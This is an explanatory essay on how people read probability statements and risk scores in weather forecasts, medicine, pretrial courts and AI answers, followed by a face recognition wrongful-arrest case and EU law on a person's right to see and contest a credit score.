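For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York in autumn 2002 what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow means. The choices were rain in 30 percent of the region, for 30 percent of the time, or on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and the most common answer there was 30 percent of the time. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, some people said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

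Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the form of the statement. "A 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" gives the probability of a single event without naming a reference class, so listeners choose one that fits what they want to know, such as how long it will rain. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem, meaning that three to five of every ten patients have one. Many patients thought they would have a problem in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters, and they became less anxious once the psychiatrist gave the risk as a number of patients out of ten.

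A misreading doesn't always change what people do. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how likely rain had to be before they would take an umbrella, the average answer was 56 percent among those who took a forecast's percentage to refer to days, 54 percent among those who took it to refer to time, and 51 percent among those who took it to refer to the region.

People may also understand forecasts better than these figures suggest. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) argues that "30% of the days like tomorrow" is hard to picture, so people avoid that answer even if they have the right idea. More people chose the correct answer when it referred to 30 percent of an ensemble of forecasts for tomorrow. The paper also cites an American survey that asked about the same kind of forecast twice, with slightly different answer choices. Of the respondents, 29 percent were right the first time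 and 19 percent the second, and only 7 percent were right both times.

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63 percent of Americans chose the correct interpretation of "Precipitation: 80%". But the correct option was "There is an 80% probability that it will rain tomorrow in your area", which people could choose without knowing what the 80 percent is a share of. The number of people who appear to misunderstand a forecast therefore depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

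### "24 of 100 people like you"

The obvious remedy is to name the reference class. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". It also accepts a percentage when the sentence names the reference class, as in "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes".

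Health researchers often recommend the phrase "people like you", which leaves unclear what the people have in common. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest two more exact wordings for doctors: 100 individuals "with the same characteristics as you" and 100 individuals "with the same estimated risk as you". A calibration check supports only the second, because it compares people who received the same score. The bank can therefore say that about 24 of every 100 applicants with Ana's score default. If it says "24 of 100 people like you", she may assume that it compared her with other long-term tenants, when it ignored her tenancy. A letter listing the facts the system used would show her that her tenancy was not among them.

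Sources disagree on whether a frequency ("24 of 100") is easier to understand than a percentage ("24 percent"). Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Fracture Probability*, says that people consistently find frequencies easier. But a Croatian trial, *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, gave 245 students and consumers medical summaries with either percentages or frequencies and found no difference in comprehension.

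*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) is a large review of research on health probabilities, covering 466 findings from 161 articles. It reports strong evidence that a percentage and the matching rate per 100 seem equally large to people, and that a chance seems larger when written as "1 in X". Ana would therefore probably find "about 1 in 4" more worrying than "24 percent". The companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), is about whether people can find, remember, compare and calculate with such numbers. Most of its evidence is weak or insufficient, largely because few of the studies are comparable. However, one large study found that each extra decimal place, up to three, made a percentage harder to remember.

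Frequencies have a clearer advantage when people have to combine several numbers. Suppose a clinic tells a woman that its test detects 80 percent of breast cancers and that hers came back positive. Her own chance of having cancer may be far below 80 percent:

1. Of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer.
2. The test is positive for 80 of those 100.
3. It is also positive for 990 of the 9,900 women who don't have cancer.
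4. That makes 1,070 positive results, of which 80, or about 7.5 percent, are from women with cancer.

*Visual aids improve diagnostic inferences and metacognitive judgment calibration* (Garcia-Retamero, Cokely and Hoffrage, 2015) describes an earlier study in which 95 of 100 doctors, given this kind of problem in percentages, put the woman's chance of cancer at about 80 percent. In the paper's own study, 108 Spanish hospital patients worked on three such problems, stated as frequencies. Patients who saw only the numbers got 32 percent of the answers right, and those who also saw a grid of small squares representing the women got 55 percent right. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a trial with 329 medical and psychology students in which more found the right answer with frequencies (36 percent) than with odds (22 percent),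 but most still got it wrong.

The Spanish patients believed on average that 72 percent of their answers were right, whether or not they had seen the grid. Someone who misreads a risk score may be just as sure of their reading, and so see no reason to ask what the score means.

### Words in place of numbers

Telling Ana that her risk is "moderate" would be even less precise than giving her a percentage. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how people without medical training read such terms. The average meaning of "rare" ranged from 7 to 21 percent across studies, and that of "common" from 34 to 71 percent. European guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01 to 0.1 percent of cases, but the public's pooled estimate for the word was 10 percent, a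 hundred times the upper limit.

This error makes side effects seem more likely than they are. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of ten trials, also found that people expected more side effects when a leaflet described the risk in words than when it gave numbers.

Experts don't necessarily agree on what the words mean either. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, asked people what "likely" meant in an avalanche warning. When they had to answer with a frequency, 54 percent of the public and 53 percent of the professional forecasters gave a figure of 50 percent or less. When members of the public answered with a percentage, only 18 percent gave a figure that low.

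Andreadis and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 samples, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words, though doctors sometimes use words instead because they think patients dislike numbers. Ancker and colleagues later reviewed the evidence on preferences and rated it as weak. A letter that gives both the word and the number would at least let Ana see what the bank means by "moderate".

### Patients and the meaning of "high"

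People can understand what a number refers to and still disagree about whether it is large. Nguyen reports that patients often regard a fracture risk of 20 percent or more as low or intermediate, although doctors class it as high. In a study Nguyen cites, researchers asked women how high their risk of fracture would have to be for them to accept medication. The median answer was 10 percent among women who were good with numbers and 5 percent among those who were less so. Two women with the same score could therefore make different decisions about treatment, even if they felt the same way about fractures and pills.

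Many patients are never told their estimated risk. In an international survey, 332 women who had osteoporosis or were at risk of a fracture rated the importance of information about their fracture risk at 6.2 out of 7 on average, but only 56 percent had received any from a health professional.

Nguyen argues that patients also need to know what a fracture would do to them and how far treatment would reduce the risk. "Your risk is 20 percent, and treatment could reduce it to 10" gives a patient something to act on. Nguyen argues this in support of a particular tool, BONEcheck, and acknowledges that it is uncertain whether better communication changes behaviour. Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence of an effect on health behaviour or intentions for only three techniques: the "1 in X" format, anecdotes, and describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. All three can change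 how people act without improving their understanding of the risk.

For Ana, the equivalent of the treatment information would be "24 percent for this loan, 18 percent for a smaller one". She would know what to ask for without having to judge whether 24 percent is high.

A stated probability can also frighten people who can do little about it. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* (Ji and Wang, 2026) uses the term "predictive anxiety" for the distress a pregnant woman feels when she is given a probability and takes it as a verdict. It describes a woman whose risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, rises from "moderate" to "high" on an AI dashboard at 22 weeks. Her doctors schedule weekly visits and an extra scan to keep her safe, but she may take each appointment as more proof that something is wrong.

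This example is imaginary. Ji and Wang draw on studies of ordinary prenatal screening, where false alarms cause short-term anxiety even after doctors rule out the problem. They acknowledge that almost no research directly examines how AI risk predictions affect pregnant women's mental health. Screening is a reasonable comparison, but a woman usually has a screening test once, while an AI system may update her score throughout the pregnancy. That could produce more false alarms, or make each one easier to dismiss.

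### Judges, lawyers and risk scores

Court officials see risk estimates far more often than patients do, but they still don't seem to agree on what the numbers mean. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, gave 298 American judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial officers a case description with a randomly assigned risk estimate of 30 percent, 40 percent, 50 percent or a range from 30 to 50 percent. Which version participants saw made no difference to their decisions about release. They either interpreted the figure in their own way or made up their own criteria for risk.

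A range of 30 to 50 percent gives a judge less information than a single estimate of 40 percent, or at least should make the judge more cautious about relying on it. If officials treat the two alike, a defendant gains nothing when a tool discloses its margin of error. If they also treated 30 and 50 percent alike, an accurate score would help the defendant no more than an inaccurate one.

Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, tested 246 people who work in pretrial courts. Some saw the chance that a defendant would succeed on release and others saw the chance of failure, given as either a probability or a frequency. Neither difference affected their recommendations. In the health research, by contrast, describing an outcome as a gain or a loss often matters. The results may differ because court officials have settled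 habits that a change of wording doesn't affect.

Participants were more likely to attach conditions to release when the risk was high than when it was low, but only if the defendant was white. A score can be calibrated within each racial group and still have less influence on decisions about black defendants. Both experiments used written cases, so real hearings might turn out differently.

A risk label can mislead even when it identifies a higher-risk group. Judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that can flag a defendant as at high risk of violence. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* analysed court data from October 2017 to December 2018. About 1 percent of flagged defendants released before trial were charged with a new violent crime, compared with about half of 1 percent of people without the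 flag. The flagged group had about twice the risk, but a judge who hears "high risk of violence" in a hearing that may last less than a minute is unlikely to take that to mean a 1 in 100 chance.

As with the bank's loans, outcomes are missing for everyone the judges didn't release, who may include the most dangerous of the flagged defendants. Police also don't solve every violent crime. The true risk among all flagged defendants could therefore be higher than 1 percent, but it would have to be many times higher to match what most people take the label to mean.

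The flag also means different things in different places. In the data the tool's developers used, 7 percent of people with the highest violence score were rearrested for a violent crime. The Appeal reports a figure of 3 percent for flagged defendants in Kentucky and 1 percent for defendants overall. Kentucky's training materials nevertheless said that flagged people were 17 times more likely to commit violence. When a reporter asked about this claim, the court system called it a mistake.

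Defence lawyers could point this out, but Sharlyn Grace, who runs the Chicago Community Bond Fund, said she had seen them contest a high score only a few times. She thinks even they don't know what the categories mean. The court says it trained its judges and staff. Sandra Mayson, a law professor, thinks tools that state probabilities clearly could help people see how small the risk usually is. A judge who had to say "I am detaining you because of a 1 percent risk" would also have to defend the threshold, which the word "high" hides.

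### Readers of AI output

Many people now get an AI system's assessment as text without a number, and judge how sure it is from the way it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers had computed from its token probabilities.

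Participants generally trusted the answers too much. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same task, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability, most of which the answers didn't convey to readers.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes. A bank that replaces a score with a page of fluent reasoning about Ana may therefore persuade its loan officers that the assessment is more reliable than it is. It may also persuade Ana and discourage her from objecting.

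Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's token probabilities, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But participants who also had to answer the questions did no better. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to correct it. Ana would often know enough to correct a doubtful assessment, since it is about her own life.

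The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are now old. Its results about readers may well still hold, but matching the words to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is informative, and some newer models' confidence is barely informative.

A number is easier to check than a phrase, but people may not respond to its accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with online workers in the United States. In one, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They read a borrower's details, said how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then revise their answer. They earned up to 10 cents for each good decision and lost up to 10 cents for each bad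 one.

Some participants saw the raw output of a neural network and others saw a calibrated version. Calibration cut the average error from about 9 points to 1 for rain and from 6 points to 1 for loans. It had almost no effect on how closely people's actions followed the predictions or how much they said they trusted the system.

This is weaker evidence against calibration than it sounds. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between the prediction and the participant's rating. Their calibration method changes the predictions but not their order, so someone who approves more readily when the number is higher would behave much as before. A bank cares about the applicants near its threshold, where a change from 24 to 18 percent reverses the decision even if the correlation stays the same.

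Nizri and colleagues did get people to follow the predictions more closely by deliberately distorting them. They started from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, which holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. It describes the weight that people give to a stated probability p as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

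If γ is 0.71, as estimated for Americans, people treat a stated 90 percent as about 79 percent and a stated 24 percent as about 29 percent. The researchers adjusted the displayed probabilities to offset this distortion, so that people would perceive the calibrated values. In both experiments, people's actions then followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone.

If the bank used this method in a letter to Ana, the researchers' formula would turn her 24 percent risk of default into about 18 percent. If the bank stated her chance of repayment instead, 76 percent would become about 91 percent, which implies a 9 percent risk of default. Both risks are below the bank's 20 percent threshold, so she would reasonably conclude that it had rejected her by mistake. Once the bank adjusts a number to produce the right reaction, she can no longer check it against the threshold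 or other borrowers' records.

### Whether to state the uncertainty

A margin of error may confuse people who already struggle with a single percentage. Riley and colleagues want developers of medical prediction models to calculate the uncertainty in each patient's estimated risk and make it available, but they do not recommend that doctors tell patients about it by default.

They give three reasons. First, a risk of 30 percent already expresses uncertainty, since nobody knows whether the patient will be among the 30 in 100 who have the outcome or the 70 who don't. A second layer of uncertainty may only confuse patients. Second, it may make them anxious or reduce their trust in the doctor. Finally, the same range means different things to different people. Suppose a model estimates the risk of prostate cancer at 0.5 percent, with a range from 0.1 to 10 percent. A man of 85 with several other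 illnesses may decide that even 10 percent is low enough to skip a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 may want more tests.

Riley and colleagues also show how much uncertainty a single figure can leave out. They built two models of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from the records of 40,830 patients and the other from only 500. The second model estimated one patient's risk at 24 percent, with a range from about 8 to 58 percent. A doctor who saw only the 24 percent would not know that the estimate barely distinguished a low risk from a very high one.

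Uncertainty about a model can even change the best single estimate of a risk. In another example, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5 percent. The model's equation gives 5.1 percent, but the average over the plausible versions of the model is 4.7 percent, so he should decline. He benefits from the averaging even if nobody explains it to him.

Patient groups that the researchers consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain the predictions about them were, which is one reason to tell them. One member, from a group for people affected by a rare bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been. Knowing the range might have led to different treatment. The member considered it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients that predictions are uncertain, but accepted that some would rather not hear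 the details.

The strongest reason to tell people is that they can't object to a weakness they don't know about. Someone who hears only "24 percent" has no reason to ask for another test, a second opinion or a different model. The argument for discretion also assumes that the doctor wants what is best for the patient. A bank that keeps quiet about its margin of error avoids appeals, so it shouldn't be the one to decide whether the truth would upset Ana.

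Schmude and colleagues' interviews suggest that people rarely ask how reliable a prediction is. So if the range is given only on request, as a compromise, those who most need it may be the least likely to ask for it.

The bank could instead tell everyone only what the range means for the decision: "Our estimate is uncertain enough that your real risk could be above or below our limit." This avoids a second set of percentages, and anyone who wants the figures can ask for them. It seems a better default than saying nothing about the range, though nobody has tested whether people would understand it or act on it.

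### Whom the studies tested

Few of these studies tested people whom a decision was about, and none tested people who had just received an unwelcome one.

| Source | Who took part | Whom or what the number concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | 750 members of the public | The weather |
| Andreadis and colleagues | 33 studies of laypeople, 14 of which included patients | Mostly imagined illnesses and side effects |
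| Garcia-Retamero and colleagues | 108 hospital patients | Imagined test results |
| Survey cited by Nguyen | 332 women with or at risk of osteoporosis | Their own risk of a fracture |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 298 court officials and lawyers | Imagined defendants |
| Zottola and colleagues | 246 people who work in pretrial courts | Imagined defendants |
| Steyvers and colleagues | 301 users | A language model's answers |
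| Nizri and colleagues | 325 online workers | The weather, or other people's loans |

The women at risk of a fracture come closest to Ana's position, because the risk was their own. But they were deciding whether to accept a treatment a doctor had offered, and nobody had refused them anything. People who have just lost something may read a number more carefully or be too upset to read it at all.

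Ji and Wang propose research on pregnant women that would begin to fill the gap. Hospitals would introduce an AI risk tool in stages, measure anxiety with standard questionnaires before and after, and interview some of the women about how they understood their scores.

A lender could run a more direct test on people it has just refused. It would randomly send each of them one of four letters:

1. The decision and the main reasons for it.
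2. The same letter plus "Your risk of default is 24 percent", with the person's own figure.
3. The same letter plus "Of 100 applicants with your score, about 24 default. We refuse loans above 20."
4. The third letter plus a sentence on whether the margin of error crosses the limit.

A few weeks later, researchers would ask each person what they thought the percentage was a percentage of, how distressed they felt, and what they had done since. Independent reviewers, who wouldn't know which letter each person had received, would check every file against the original documents to find refusals based on a mistake. A good letter would lead more people with those refusals to appeal, without causing a similar rise in appeals from everyone else.

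The study would have to be large. Suppose that 5 percent of refusals are mistaken, and that 10 percent of the people affected appeal after the plainest letter and 20 percent after a fuller one. Researchers would need about 200 mistaken refusals for each letter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. That means about 4,000 refused applicants for each letter, or 16,000 in all. A small bank couldn't run this study alone, but a large lender could, as could several banks using the same letters.

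## What the law lets a person do with a stated confidence

Even a well-worded letter won't help Ana unless the bank has to send it and somebody has to listen when she disputes the number in it. The law on both points is developing quickly for people whom the police arrest after a face recognition search, because a wrong number can lead to jail.

### Robert Dillon's 93 percent

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a young girl whether she wanted to leave with him. A police officer photographed a computer screen playing the surveillance video. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures of the man to other forces, and someone at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face recognition search. O'Connell later applied for a warrant to arrest Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away, and wrote that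 the photographs had "revealed a 93% match on facial features". A judge signed the warrant. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges two months later.

Dillon sued in June 2026 with the backing of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from July, alleges that O'Connell treated the score as a near-certain identification and kept the evidence against the match from the judge. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer. Dillon had told O'Connell by telephone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days either side. The warrant application left out all of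 this, as well as the police department's own rule that face recognition results are only leads.

Citing documents that the other side had to hand over, Dillon's lawyers now say that a patrol officer ran the search and pasted the words "Similarity: 93%" into an email that called the result a match (Torpey, 2026, *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*). Three days later, an analyst in the same office ran the suspect's picture through several other face recognition programs and found nothing. According to the lawyers, nobody compared the two results or told the Jacksonville Beach police about the second. On 30 November 2026, the lawyers asked the court for permission to add these allegations to the lawsuit. The city opposes the request, and the allegations have yet to go to trial.

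If the new account is right, the best evidence against the 93 percent figure existed within three days of the search. Dillon's lawyers obtained it only through a lawsuit, long after the charges against him were dropped.

### From a similarity score to a probability

The 93 percent is a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the suspect. That probability also depends on how often innocent people score as high and how many people the software searched, which the score does not include.

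Take some invented numbers. Suppose that one innocent face in a million scores 93 or more against the suspect's picture.

1. The software searches photographs of 10 million people and returns about 10 innocent ones.
2. Suppose that the culprit is in the database too, and also scores at least 93. The list then has about 11 names.
3. With nothing else to tell them apart, each person on the list has a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit, or about 9 percent.

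In the example, the odds are ten to one that Dillon is innocent. An officer who heard only that one innocent face in a million scores so high might think the odds were a million to one against his innocence. The officer would be mistaking the chance that an innocent person scores so high for the chance that a person who scores so high is innocent.

Nine percent is also too high unless the culprit is certain to be in the database. If there is only an even chance of that, the figure for each of the 11 candidates falls to about 5 percent. If the culprit isn't there, the figure is zero, however high the scores are. The chance also falls as the database grows. FACES, a system that many Florida police forces use, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the complaint. If each image showed a different person, a search at the same error rate would return 38 or 39 innocent people, and each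 name on the list would have less than a 3 percent chance of being the right one.

The search still has value because it cuts 10 million people to 11. An investigator who then checked where each of the 11 had been that night might well find the culprit, but would need to know that there were 11. The complaint alleges that O'Connell never learned how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored.

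### A second opinion that repeats the first

The police looked for confirmation by showing the restaurant manager Dillon's photograph among those of five other men. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure" it was him, though she had been busy that night and had not seen most of what happened. The police never showed photographs to the girl, who, according to the newer filing, had described a man in his sixties. The five other men in the lineup were roughly 44 to 54 years old.

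The complaint's main objection would apply even to a careful lineup. The software picks a person because he looks like the culprit, and the police then fill the rest of the lineup with people who look like him. Even if he is innocent, he is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than the others do, so a witness who chooses him adds very little evidence that he is guilty.

How much a witness's choice raises the probability of guilt depends on how often she would choose an innocent lookalike. In the example, the probability before she chooses is 9 percent, or odds of 1 to 10. Assume she picks the real culprit 80 percent of the time. If an innocent suspect looked no more like the culprit than the other five men, she might pick him one time in six. Her choice would then multiply the odds by 0.80 / 0.167, or 4.8, and raise the probability of guilt to about 32 percent. If she would pick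 an innocent lookalike 60 percent of the time, her choice would multiply the odds by only 1.33 and raise the probability to 12 percent. The suspect would then be about 88 percent likely to be innocent, despite a 93 percent match and a witness who is 100 percent sure.

The complaint counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face recognition matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs. The count can't show how often face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests or how many errors never became public.

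### What courts have required of the police

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, held that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. The case, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, concerns a face recognition match. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer. Meredith refused to dismiss the suit.

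Meredith also refused, for now, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. The judge saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling leaves much undecided. At this stage a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer relied on the match alone, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A trial court's decision also doesn't bind other courts. Most importantly, the ruling concerns a match with nothing to support it, and most disputes will be about what counts as support. A higher score presumably doesn't count, since it is part of the same conclusion by the same software. It is less clear whether a lineup built around the match does.

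One court has already sided with an officer who used such a lineup. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff over a carjacking after a face recognition search and a lineup in which the victim picked her photograph. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports the judge's findings that her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause and that the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared her. Her lawyer planned to appeal. Dillon's case also involves a lineup, which makes it harder to win than Osorio's. But he alleges that O'Connell already had the contrary evidence, so he could win without persuading the court that such a lineup is worthless as evidence. According to the complaint, Detroit and Indiana have rules that bar police from arresting anyone based only on a match and a photo lineup.

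An Ohio judge reached a conclusion close to Meredith's by comparing a facial recognition match to an anonymous informant's tip, which isn't enough for probable cause by itself. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* describes the ruling, which excluded evidence against a murder suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert. The comparison is good because a tip may be worth following up, but a judge wants to know where it came from. The judge who issued the search warrant had no way to ask. A brief by defence lawyers and others, NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), says the detective wrote only that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center". The facial recognition search had produced photographs of several people.

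A defendant needs to know that a face recognition search took place in order to challenge it. In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors must disclose any use of face recognition and how it contributed to the case, according to the privacy group EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026). The court declined to set a rigid checklist, so a defendant may still have to argue for particular items, such as the similarity score, the error rate at that score and the other candidates the search returned.

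The score can help the defence as well as the police. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives ran a poor photograph through FACES, which led them to arrest Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug deal. According to the complaint, the software had given the match a low confidence, but an analyst told the officers that Lynch was the likely culprit. The low score would have given Lynch a reason to doubt the match, but he could not get it, or enough other information to challenge the search, through the legal process before trial.

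### Ana's file and her score in the European Union

These rulings are about arrests and criminal trials, but Ana has only lost a loan. If she lives in the European Union, her main tool is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

Under Article 15, Ana can demand a copy of the personal data the bank holds about her, normally free and within a month. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examination script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments of a person as well as facts. The 24 percent is an assessment of Ana, so she has a strong claim to it. She can also get the file used to produce it, and Article 16 lets her have mistakes corrected. Seeing and correcting the file would help Ben more than any explanation of the model, because his file contains a stranger's debts.

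The right of access covers only data that the bank already has. If the bank has calculated that Ana's 24 percent could be anywhere from 18 to 30, she can argue that this range is information about her. If the bank never calculated a range, she can't get one under Article 15 and would need another rule that required the bank to calculate it.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing credit can qualify. A bank would usually rely on the exception for decisions that are necessary for entering into a contract. Even then, Ana can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. But Article 22 doesn't require the reviewer to have more information than the software used, and many banks can avoid the article by having a loan officer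 make the final decision.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that people will pay their debts and sells the results to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

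The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the case before the Court, the lender refused the loan almost every time the score was poor. The Court reasoned that people might otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either party. The agency could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

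The judgment doesn't define "strongly". Suppose that loan officers at one bank approve 2 of every 100 applicants whom the software would refuse, and officers at another bank approve 30. The first bank surely draws strongly on the score. The second might say that its officers make the decisions, but an applicant could reply that the score still determined the outcome in the other 70 cases. The numbers alone can't resolve this, because the officers might have approved those 30 applicants after reading their files or to meet a sales target.

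A person faces a further difficulty when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA knows the score and how it was calculated, while the bank knows its own threshold. A person who asks only SCHUFA may learn exactly how it reached 24 percent without learning that the bank's threshold was 20.

### Dun and Bradstreet: an explanation, but of what?

Article 15 also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Scholars argued for years about what this requires. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of a particular decision, only to a general account of how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information meaningful to the person must amount to an explanation.

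The Court largely settled that dispute in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her finances as inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the outcome would have changed if her data had been different.

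It also held that a company cannot withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. The company must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

An explanation of the kind the Court suggested could show Ana roughly where the threshold is, even if the bank never states it. Suppose the bank tells her that with €200 more income a month her risk would have been 21 percent and it would still have refused her, but that with €300 more it would have been 19 percent and she would have got the loan. She then knows the threshold is between 19 and 21 percent. If the bank says only that €300 more would have been enough, she learns what to aim for but not how many percentage points she missed by. The Court left the choice of explanation to the national court, so she can't count on getting the more useful one.

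The judgment doesn't mention margins of error, but it could arguably be extended to them. The Court held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their side and contest the decision, and someone who doesn't know that a forecast rests on 200 past borrowers can't easily argue that it might be four points too high. Of the three kinds of evidence for a challenge, wrong data and overlooked evidence are clearly within what the Court has required, because both come from comparing the file with the person's life. Providing the third, disagreement among equally good models, would oblige the bank to build models it had no other use for, and no ruling of the Court requires that.

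In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that the law require companies that draw risky conclusions about people to show that their data are relevant and their methods statistically reliable. That would cover calibration and error directly. The closest the GDPR comes to this, or to Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision, is a passage in its preamble asking companies to use appropriate statistical procedures and keep the risk of errors low. Courts use the preamble to interpret the articles, but it creates no right by itself.

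### Newer European rules on credit and AI

The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries were due to apply through national law from 20 November 2026, gives people a more specific right. If a lender assesses someone's creditworthiness by automated means, the person can ask for a human to explain the assessment, hear their view and review the decision. The explanation has to cover the logic of the processing and the risks it involves. A lender that refuses someone credit must also tell them that it used automated processing and how to contest the result, so the applicant no longer has to ask.

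The word "risks" could help Ana. She could argue that the main risk of a forecast is that it is wrong, so the bank should tell her how wrong it might be. The bank could answer that the word refers to risks to her privacy. The directive is too new for any court to have chosen between these readings. It also excludes loans for buying a home, so it would not cover Ana if she wanted the money to buy her flat.

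Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when someone uses a high-risk AI system as a basis for a decision that significantly affects a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The person can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human had the final say, so a bank can't avoid the duty to explain by having a loan officer make the final decision.

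It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply to the bank's system. The article falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules that define and govern high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Ana could argue that her right to an explanation applies from August 2026, because the postponed rules are in a different chapter. The bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the definition takes effect, so she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

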